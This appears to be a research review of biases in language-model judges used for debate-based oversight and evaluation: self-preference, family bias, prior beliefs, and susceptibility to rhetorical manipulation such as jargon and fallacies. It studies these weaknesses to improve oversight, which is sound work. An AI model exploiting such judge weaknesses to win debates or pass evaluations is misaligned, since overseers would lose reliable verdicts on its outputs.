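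Someone with existing debate transcripts could run only the judges. Models excluded from the original panel because they were related to a debater would also have to judge the transcripts, but their verdicts would not count towards the ranking. The records would need to include each judge's verdict on each transcript, because a panel's majority verdict discards the differences between judges that the lift measures. They would also need the exact model and version of every judge and debater, so that an analyst could distinguish a model judging itself from a model judging its sibling.

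## Could the judge's preference be correct?

A Qwen judge that supports Qwen more than other judges do may be right, and the others may have missed something. Comparing judges with one another can't settle this. Settling it requires a quality anchor, a measure of which side was better that doesn't depend on the judges under test. Examples include an answer key, a program that runs the code, and human ratings. The studies below apply such anchors to written answers, not debates.

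### Three explanations

The family's work may really be better. The judge may instead reward a style that it finds familiar. Or the judge may make the same mistakes as its family, so that the family's errors look correct to it. When the right answer is known, these explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | The family's wrong answer meets a right one | An unrelated model's wrong answer replaces the family's | Someone rewrites both answers in one style |
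|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | The judge picks the right answer | The judge picks the right answer | No change |
| Familiar style | The judge often picks the wrong answer | It picks the wrong answer less often | The lean shrinks |
| Shared mistakes | The judge often picks the wrong answer | It picks the wrong answer just as often, if the mistake is the same | No change |

A judge that makes the same mistakes as other models in its family gives those models undeserved wins, even though it isn't favouring anyone. Disguising the style of the answers won't help with that, but showing the judge the correct answer might.

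### When the right answer is known

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, gave 11 judges from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families maths problems, factual questions and coding tasks with checkable results. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, seeing each pair in both orders. When the large models preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it picked its own. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still picked it 86% of the time.

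Both figures can be true because Qwen was rarely wrong. Suppose it answers 96 of 100 such problems correctly, and votes for itself on 92 of those and on three of the other four. Then 92 of its 95 votes for itself are correct, or 97%.

Chen and colleagues call a judge's vote for its own wrong answer harmful self-preference. The quality of the answer can't explain such a vote, but the vote doesn't prove favouritism either. A judge that couldn't solve the problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, and might have picked the wrong answer whoever had written it.

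Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They reran four earlier studies this way, including the one by Chen and colleagues, for a total of 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after they subtracted the judges' support for the replacement answers. On the maths problems, nothing remained for seven of the 11 judges. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 20 percentage points, though it had only 20 wrong answers to test.

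The results were similar, but noisier, when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. If the judges had favoured particular mistakes, they should have supported a different wrong answer less than one that matched their own. Most of them probably found the questions too hard. However, if some of the replacements came from models in the judge's own family, the test also subtracted any favouritism towards that family. The 10.4% therefore applies to a judge's own answers, and may understate a lean towards the whole family.

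### Are stronger judges fairer?

Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to pick their own wrong answers, at least in maths and factual questions. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find the opposite. It took the win rate that a judge gives its own answers and subtracted the win rate that a panel of three unrelated models gives them. The difference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the much larger 14B version.

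*Beyond the Surface* averages over all prompts, including the many on which a strong model deserves to win, while the other study isolates the questions the judge got wrong. A judge that picks winners at random also looks very biased in *Beyond the Surface* if its own answers are poor, because it gives itself half of the wins and the panel gives it few.

In Roytburg and colleagues' rerun, the smallest models did roughly that. The table covers Qwen 2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and includes only cases where the panel thought the judge's own answer was worse.

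| Judge size | Average vote for its own worse answer | Extra support compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favours their own answers. An evaluator should still prefer the 32B judge to the 0.5B one, but shouldn't let it judge its own answers.

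Reasoning before the verdict may help a judge detect wrong answers in general without making it any fairer to other models. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they reasoned at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues used the replacement answers as a control, they found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and some Qwen judges got worse.

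### Rubrics that a program can check

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 newer judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In rubric-based grading, the judge reads one answer and decides whether it meets a specific criterion, such as passing a certain code test. A program had already checked whether each answer met each criterion. Using only the criteria that an answer failed, Pombal and colleagues divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

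On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests it had failed itself and 1.9% of the tests that unrelated models had failed, a ratio of 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and Qwen3-235B's was 0.83, which is compatible with no bias. The effect was much smaller on IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 ratios there were above 1, but none exceeded 1.5, and GPT-5's 1.47 came from seven errors in 32 chances.

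A strong model's failures may be subtler and so harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore looked at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. GPT-5 still wrongly passed its own code about 5.5 times as often as Claude's. This seems to conflict with Roytburg and colleagues' result, where most of the effect vanished under a similar control. However, the two studies used different models and different controls, and two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when it wrote the code, it may well misread the problem the same way as a judge, and its own code will look right. Claude's code may contain a different bug that GPT-5 can detect. Shared mistakes could therefore largely explain the ratio of 20.

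That ratio is also less precise than its published interval of 16.6 to 24.6 suggests. LiveCodeBench had about 32 tests per problem, so GPT-5's 337 failed tests could come from only a dozen or so programs. The interval is too narrow because its calculation treats each test as separate evidence.

There is also some evidence that familiar style contributes to the preference. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges which code they had written themselves. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge correctly claimed and 0.72 for its own code that it failed to recognise. But a judge may also be more likely to claim code that it thinks is good. Predictability doesn't fully explain the preference, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of programs that judges found most predictable.

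In *Beyond the Surface*, another model rewrote both answers in the same lively style, and the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, as the familiar-style explanation predicts. But having one model rewrite both answers may also have made them more equal in quality, in which case even a judge that chose at random would have looked less biased.

### Human ratings as the anchor

Open-ended answers have no key, so the Amazon team behind *Play Favorites* used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored every answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and faithfulness. The same nine models then scored the answers as judges. The team fitted this regression:

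$$\tilde S_{idmj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_{idm} + \gamma_j \mathbf{1}[m=j] + \lambda_{F(j)} \mathbf{1}[m\neq j,\ F(m)=F(j)] + \eta_d + \varepsilon_{idmj}$$

The left side is the score that judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on quality $d$, and $S_{idm}$ is the average human rating of the same answer. $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self-bias $\gamma_j$ applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bias $\lambda_{F(j)}$ only to answers from other models in its family. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for each quality and random error. If $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives an answer that humans rate at 0.5 a score of 0.40 if a model from another family wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

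The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own, especially on faithfulness. The effects were small, around 0.02 when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1, but a gap of that size can change which of two good models ranks higher.

The equation assumes that a judge's scores rise linearly with human scores, though the team also tried curves and the conclusions held. It also assumes that the average human rating measures quality without error, and that the judge's tastes match people's except for its self-preference. If a judge likes bullet points more than people do, and its own answers are full of them, the regression counts that taste as self-bias.

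### Holding quality equal

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids human raters by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two benchmark judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones in both orders, and Yang and colleagues counted the pairs in which it picked its own answer both times.

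Yang and colleagues needed a baseline because a judge that follows position will seldom pick the same answer twice when the order is swapped. They had each model judge equally good answers by two other models, one of which was designated the target. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer both times on 74.1% of pairs and, in the baseline, the target's on 43.4%, a bias of 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 19.3% and 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models were biased towards their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three were close to zero.

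The baseline can't remove general style preferences, although Yang and colleagues write that it removes these too. The choice of target is arbitrary, so a judge that favors bullet points will find them in the target only about as often as in the other answer. The baseline is therefore about half the rate at which the judge is consistent, whatever styles it prefers. A preference for a style that the judge itself uses still counts as self-preference.

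A bias score near zero can also be meaningless. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001, but it nearly always chose by position, so it picked its own answer in both orders on only 0.7% of pairs. Yang and colleagues sensibly require a judge to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the two answers' scores differ by 2.5 points or more. Thirteen of the 20 models met this requirement.

### What errors in the anchor do

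Human ratings are noisy too. This noise shifts the bias estimate in a particular direction, so averaging over many answers doesn't remove its effect.

Suppose a rating $S$ is the true quality $Q$ plus random error. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of the variation among one model's ratings that comes from real differences in quality. The best estimate of an answer's quality then lies between its own rating and the average quality $\bar Q_m$ of the model that wrote it:

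$$E[Q \mid S, m] = \rho S + (1-\rho)\bar Q_m.$$

If a strong and a weak model get the same rating for an answer, the strong model was probably unlucky and the weak one lucky. A judge that sees the true quality will prefer the strong model's answer, and the regression will count this as bias. Instead of $\gamma$, it estimates

$$\hat\gamma = \gamma + \beta(1-\rho)(\bar Q_{\text{own}} - \bar Q_{\text{other}}).$$

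Noise therefore makes strong models look self-favouring and weak ones look self-critical. In *Play Favorites*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive bias and the small Llama 3 8B had a negative one. These results are close to the pattern noise would produce.

The error could be large enough to matter. Agreement among the raters averaged only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If 0.28 is roughly the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.54 for the average of three. Suppose also that $\beta$ is 0.8 and that a judge's own answers are 0.05 better than the rest. A fair judge would then appear to have a self-bias of 0.8 × (1 − 0.54) × 0.05, about 0.018, which is nearly as large as the reported effects.

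The Amazon team acknowledges that variable ratings can inflate the estimates, and offers several replies:

- All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. The team points out that alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly every answer gets top marks. That is true, but when nearly every score is the same, the ratings also contain little information about which answer was better.
- The results were similar when the team used scores from an excluded model family in place of the human ones. This makes peculiarities of the human raters a less likely explanation. But model scores are noisy too, and their noise would push the estimates in the same direction.
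- The bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet survived the removal of the two weakest models, although every model's bias became slightly smaller. For strong models, the formula predicts such a fall, because their advantage over the remaining models is smaller.

The replies make the direction of the bias more credible than its size. With three raters per answer, the team could also have estimated how reliable the ratings were and subtracted the error.

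Two answers with equal scores can still differ in quality, so matching answers by score doesn't rule out that the judge's preference is correct. Yang and colleagues' two benchmark judges had a rank correlation of 0.66, and three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs. But noise in the scores alone would make better models look more biased, and Yang and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's quality and its bias. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main source of their results.

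An anchor that shares the judge's preferences can also hide a bias. For HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the ground truth. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five, had a self-preference ratio of 1.00. When they excluded its model family from the vote, the ratio rose to 1.26.

### Judges that mark themselves down

Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative bias is too large to dismiss, and noise can't explain it, because the model's answers scored well. But the bias may not be a general trait, since the same model was too lenient towards its own failed code in Pombal and colleagues' test, and roughly neutral on the medical conversations. Yang and colleagues' result also depends on GPT-5 and Gemini. If those two overrate Claude's answers, a fair Claude judge will appear to underrate them.

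GPT-4o's results show how much the choice of anchor can matter. *Play Favorites* found that GPT-4o overrated itself by the human standard. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the average of the other AI judges as the anchor and found that GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than that average. The two papers used different prompts, but both results could hold even on the same prompts if AI judges as a group like GPT-4o's answers more than people do.

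### Anchors for debates

When debate is used for oversight, the known answer to a factual motion is enough to show that a verdict was wrong. Swapping sides also cancels the effect of one kind of shared mistake, a judge's own belief in the false answer. It does not cancel mistakes within the arguments. For example, a GPT debater might make a faulty calculation that a GPT judge also accepts.

Suppose a GPT judge picks the false side in 30% of debates when GPT argues that side against Claude, and in 20% when Claude argues it against GPT. GPT may be better at defending falsehoods. If unrelated judges reading the same transcripts pick the false side 24% and 20% of the time, GPT's skill accounts for about four points of the ten-point gap. The other six are additional wrong verdicts in GPT's favour, and for oversight they count as errors whether the judge preferred a familiar style or shared GPT's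 mistakes.

When the aim is to rank debaters, the answer key can't show that those verdicts were wrong, because the GPT judge may have detected good arguments that the others did not.

A contested motion, such as whether cities should ban cars, has no right side. People can rate who argued better, but their ratings contain the same kinds of error as before, and probably more of it, since a debate is longer and harder to rate than a single answer. The evaluator can report that the judge supported GPT eight points more than three other judges or a group of human readers did. That is a lean relative to those raters, and it doesn't show that GPT got eight points more than it deserved.

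An evaluator can still create a known difference in quality by damaging a finished speech. The Amazon team checked its human raters this way, using answers with their words in reverse order. In a debate, one could replace a correct figure with a wrong one, or delete the evidence for a claim, and measure how much the judge's support drops. If a GPT judge penalises GPT debaters less than Claude debaters for the same flaws, and other judges don't, it is probably overlooking faults in its own family's work. The test doesn't establish who deserved to win the original debate.

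## Does the judge follow the arguments or its own opinion?

A judge that lets a false claim win may have been misled by the debate, or may have believed the claim all along. To tell these apart, an evaluator can ask for a verdict before the judge reads the debate, showing it only the motion, and ask again afterwards. If the motion has a known answer, the evaluator then counts the verdicts that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In this invented example, two judges each read 100 debates:

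| | Right before | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 60 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Judge B | 60 | 25 | 25 | 60 |

Each judge is as accurate after the debates as before. Judge A almost entirely ignored the debates, so its score reflects its initial opinions. Judge B changed half of its verdicts in response to the debates, correcting 25 of its 40 mistakes but abandoning 25 of its 60 correct answers. Reporting these rates as well as the totals helps, because a judge that starts out 90% right on 100 questions has only ten mistakes to correct and 90 correct answers to lose.

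Some verdicts would change even without a debate, so the evaluator should also ask for the first verdict twice. A model can give its two verdicts in separate conversations, so the first doesn't influence the second, whereas people remember what they said and may stick to it.

### Prior beliefs in human judges

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about ten technologies, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half the participants held the false belief. In the main experiment, 92 people chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

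Nineteen people corrected a wrong answer (35% of those who started out wrong), and four abandoned a right one (11% of those who started out right). The final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing, but people who guessed again would have been as likely to change a right answer as a wrong one.

Another 80 people went through consultancy, a common baseline in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions. They behaved like Judge B. Thirty-four changed their minds, but accuracy barely changed (51.3% to 48.8%) because 16 corrected a wrong answer and 18 gave up a right one. The group's average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 points after a debate.

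In this small sample, people's general belief affected whether they started out right much more than how often a debate corrected their mistakes. Of those who started out wrong, 13 of 36 people with the false general belief corrected themselves, as did 6 of 18 with the true one, about a third of each group. Accuracy rose more among people with the false belief (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than among the others (from 61.7% to 70.2%), but they also had more mistakes to correct.

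*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger views. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, 68 people judged factual claims about the disease. Half of them held mainstream beliefs about it and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

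Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues say it helped mainstream judges most, with an advantage of 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but these figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The advantages differ because consultancy lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised that of sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges gave it up 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1%. The gap between the two groups' advantages may be chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior belief was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

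The study is also a weaker test of entrenched beliefs than it looks, because participants' general views on COVID-19 hardly predicted their answers. Before the debates, sceptics judged 62.0% of the claims correctly and mainstream participants 64.2%.

### Prior beliefs in model judges

Model judges can often answer correctly before they read the arguments. When Carro and colleagues gave them no particular belief, most of the larger models started at 85% accuracy or higher and changed little. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 93% to 96%, but both changes could be due to chance. The small Gemma 3 4B clearly got worse, dropping from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the accuracy of random guessing.

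Carro and colleagues then wrote either the true or the false general belief into the judge's instructions and had it judge the same debates under each. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly moved, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but the average hid two opposite shifts. The table shows how often each judge picked the true statement before and after the debate. (The figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini with the true belief follow from their published averages.)

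| Judge | With the true belief | With the false belief | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, own beliefs | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 42 → 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 78 → 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 70 → 94 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 93 → 80 points |

Debate brought the two groups of people closer together, but it drove Claude and GPT-5.2 further towards whatever belief they had started with, as if they had searched the transcript for support. The debates were the same, so the arguments can't explain GPT-5.2's 94-point gap.

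However, an assigned belief is not quite the judge's own opinion. Carro and colleagues instructed the judge to answer from the given perspective, but also to revise it if the debate supplied strong enough reasons, and they acknowledge that it may simply have been weighing one instruction against the other. The result is most relevant to evaluators who give their judges personas, since a persona's views may decide the verdict. A persona need not make a judge less accurate, though. GPT-4o judged 78.5% of claims correctly after a debate when Rahman and colleagues gave it personas copied from their participants, compared with 69.8% without a persona. These figures are based on final verdicts, so they also reflect whatever the model would have answered without the debate.

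### Motions without an agreed answer

Many debate motions have no right answer, but a model may still pick a side when it judges them. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends, and tested five models on them, all now old. A model could say that the matter was debatable when it answered directly, or call a tie when it judged a debate. On controversial public questions, GPT-4o was neutral 58 percentage points less often as a debate judge than when it answered directly, and Claude 3.5 Haiku 75 points less often.

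The share of ties varied widely between judges but little between debaters. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8–11% of debates, GPT-4o in 33–40% and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%, whichever of the five models was debating. Radharapu and colleagues infer that a judge's stance is probably inherent, regardless of how persuasive the transcript is.

That claim is stronger than the tie rates support. They show that each judge has its own threshold for calling a tie, but not which side it picks when it names a winner. A judge can also name a winner while being neutral on the question, just as a person who has no idea whether cities should ban cars can still think that one debater made the better case. The judges' explanations are more suggestive of an opinion on the question. In moral dilemmas they often reasoned that saving more lives was better, and on scientific questions with mixed evidence they tended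 to side with "no".

An evaluator can test this directly, even without an answer key, by asking several judges for their opinion on each motion before they all read the same debate transcripts. Suppose judges who began in favour of the motion give the yes side 70% of their verdicts, and judges who began against it give the yes side 45%. The speeches can't explain the 25-point gap, but other differences between the judges might. The evaluator can remove those differences by assigning opposite opinions to a single model, though the judge may then only be obeying its instructions.

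### Swaying the judge with rhetoric

A judge with no opinion of its own can still respond to something other than the strength of the arguments. Liu and colleagues tested this in their 68 detective-story debates. Four were plain, and in the other 64 one side used a manipulative technique: jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to the first thing they hear. The side accusing the real culprit used the technique in half of these 64 debates, and the other side used it in the rest.

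With all four techniques pooled, the 369 participants' verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points from the plain version towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving the manipulation from one side to the other would therefore change a side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

No technique had a statistically significant effect alone, because the plan allowed only about 80 readers per technique. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. The experiment is decent evidence that presentation matters, but it can't show which kind of presentation. Some of the effect may be legitimate, because the longer speeches contained an extra reason.

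Liu and colleagues also screened the manipulated debates with six AI judges. They kept a debate only if at least one judge switched to the manipulated side and none switched away, and otherwise generated it again. This doesn't make the human result spurious, because the participants' verdicts were new data. But the 8.6 points apply to manipulations that had already worked on a model. An unscreened attempt would probably have a smaller effect, though a debater trained to win might have a larger one.

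A bigger limitation is that the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or object to the jargon, because Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches and copied the other side's from the plain debate. Irving and colleagues' original case for debate depends on an opponent who exposes such tricks. Liu and colleagues showed that people are susceptible to unanswered rhetoric, which is a weaker finding than their title, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, suggests.

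Weak evidence suggests that pointing out the manipulation would help. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. However, participants identified the side after giving their verdict, and someone who has just voted against a side may be more likely to call it biased.

### When a weaker judge gains from debate

Elasky and colleagues had judges label a proposed solution right or wrong with the help of a critic, and chose judges weaker than the debaters. They also had the judge label the solution without the critic, which works like a verdict before the debate. The scores below, from the online post *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge*, are macro-F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

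| Debaters / judge | Task | Solution alone | With the proposer's defence | With the critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
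| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate helped the first three judges a lot and the last two hardly at all. Nearly all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings that improved, adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of summarising it. In the last two pairings, the critics were no better than their judges, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself in 82% of cases after the proposer's defence, but in only 31% after a full debate. There were only five pairings, and the stronger judges also had the more useful critics, so we can't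 tell which condition matters more.

Even the judges that gained from debate may not have been following the arguments. The published checking rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge had checked the critic's claims before reaching a wrong one. The post is also less favourable than the paper, and attributes much of debate's benefit to "rubber stamping". Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of that drop must come from difficulty, since critics err on hard problems. A simple test of whether the critic's reasons affect the verdicts would be to give the judge only the critic's conclusion and see whether the verdicts change.

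A few months earlier, Elasky and Nakasako had reported mostly negative results. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and in nearly all of them, showing the judge only the proposed answers worked at least as well as debate. In the version with two rival solutions, adding the debate changed 21% of verdicts, and 76% of those changes were harmful, so about 16 in 100 verdicts got worse and at most five got better. Noise in the judge can't explain this, because adding two separate one-sided defences changed only 4.6% of verdicts.

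The worst failures came when both solutions were wrong. When GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini on coding problems, it was right about these cases 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two models argue confidently, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

The later format makes this mistake less likely because there is only one solution, and a critic that thinks it is wrong can say so without defending a wrong solution of its own. But the format doesn't fully explain the difference, because debate also lost to consultancy in about five of the eight earlier conditions with a single solution. The other main change was the models. The earlier judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B gained nothing in the later study either. The two sets of results are therefore fairly consistent. A weak judge gains from a more reliable second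 opinion if it is capable enough to use it, and prolonged argument adds little or does harm.

The change of metric doesn't explain the new result. A commenter on the post worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, and the researchers replied by reporting plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points for the three judges that gained. The same commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an adversary. The researchers accept that their format is not adversarial, so the positive results don't show that a judge could resist a critic determined to mislead it.

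Consultancy can also be too weak a baseline, because the proposer's defence can mislead the judge. On maths problems, gpt-oss-20B as judge scored 0.750 with the solution alone, 0.682 after the defence and 0.746 after debate. Debate avoided the harm done by the defence, much as it did for Rahman and colleagues' mainstream participants, but it did not improve on the solution alone.

### How models and people rate debate speeches

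When debates are used to rank skill, the judge has to recognise good arguments whether or not it agrees with them. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 models with people as judges of 631 opening speeches from 2021 or earlier, some by expert human debaters and others by early automated systems. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side. Judges saw one speech at a time, so the study doesn't cover rebuttals or the choice of a winner.

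The better models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen 2.5 72B agreed slightly better. Models with fewer than seven billion parameters did poorly. But strong models gave lower scores than people did and separated good speeches from bad ones more sharply. Qwen 2.5 72B scored the human experts' speeches at about 4, as people did, but scored speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at about 1.5, almost two points below the average human rating. Averaging 15 raters smooths out individual extremes, as Sternlicht and colleagues note, but that doesn't explain why nearly all the strong models deviated in the same direction.

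A model judge that scores weak speeches more harshly may make a modest difference in skill look large, which matters when the evaluator uses margins. It may not matter if the judge only names winners, since the better speech still wins.

Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write new speeches, and the best judge from each of five model groups rated them above the human experts' speeches. Three of these judges came from outside OpenAI, so a model's preference for its own family can't fully explain the ratings. The experts' speeches were transcripts of recordings, while GPT-4.1's were written in clearly structured paragraphs. No people rated the new speeches, so the higher ratings may reflect better arguments or a preference for polished text.

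### Which of these leans are biases?

The answer depends on whether the evaluator wants the truth or a ranking of debaters.

| What the judge does | When the aim is truth | When the aim is to rank skill |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a true opinion although the other side argued better | Correct | Bias |
| Keeps a false opinion although the other side argued better | Bias | Bias |
| Falls for jargon or a fallacy | Bias | Bias if the rules reward sound reasoning; part of the skill if they reward persuasion |
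| Adopts a critic's conclusion without checking it | Not necessarily a bias, but the verdict is only as good as the critic | A failure to judge the arguments |
| Names a winner on an open question | No true answer to compare with | Correct if one side argued better; bias if the judge's opinion decided |

A judge may use its own knowledge to reach the truth, but correct verdicts reached that way are not evidence that debate works. Debate is useful for oversight when the judge doesn't already know the answer. Evaluators who test debate for oversight should therefore separately report the judge's accuracy on motions it got wrong before the debate, along with the share of its initially correct answers that the debate overturned.

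In a ranking, swapping sides keeps the judge's opinion of the motion from favouring either debater, but debates decided by that opinion don't help rank them. If the opinion decides 80 of 100 motions regardless of who argues them, each debater wins one of the two debates on each of those 80, and only the other 20 motions can show which debater is better. An evaluator can avoid many of these uninformative debates by asking the judge about each candidate motion several times beforehand and keeping only those on which its answers are divided.

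## Does a panel of judges from different families remove bias?

A panel of judges from different families can outvote a judge that favours its own family, but it doesn't remove a bias that most of the judges share, such as a preference for confident prose. The benefit therefore depends on how alike the judges are, and judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Majority voting works best when the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose three judges each pick the true side of a factual motion in 80% of debates. The majority is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time, no better than a single judge, if all three err on the same debates.

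A vote can even strengthen a lean that the judges share, just as a majority vote over repeats strengthens a single judge's lean.

### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

When the right answers are known, an evaluator can measure how often judges err together. The evaluator records a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, then calculates $r$, the average correlation between these scores across all pairs of judges. If $r=0$, knowing that one judge erred on an item doesn't help predict whether another did, while $r=1$ means the judges are wrong on exactly the same items.

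If $k$ judges err about equally often, the variance of their average error is $(1+(k-1)r)/k$ times that of a single judge. For $n$ independent judges it would be $1/n$ times. Setting these equal gives the effective number of judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences, not debates, and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it departed from the most common one. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

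$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.2$$

independent judges. More judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula can't exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.6 here.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs. When Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the simulated panel was right on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

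The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on three other sets of items the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But Kohli needed the answer key to find out which judge was best, so these results are not a strong reason to use one judge. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the main set, so the panel was a better choice than a judge picked at random.

Using different families hardly made the errors more independent. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between two judges from the same family and 0.39 between two from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Kohli also tried weighting the judges unequally, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one.

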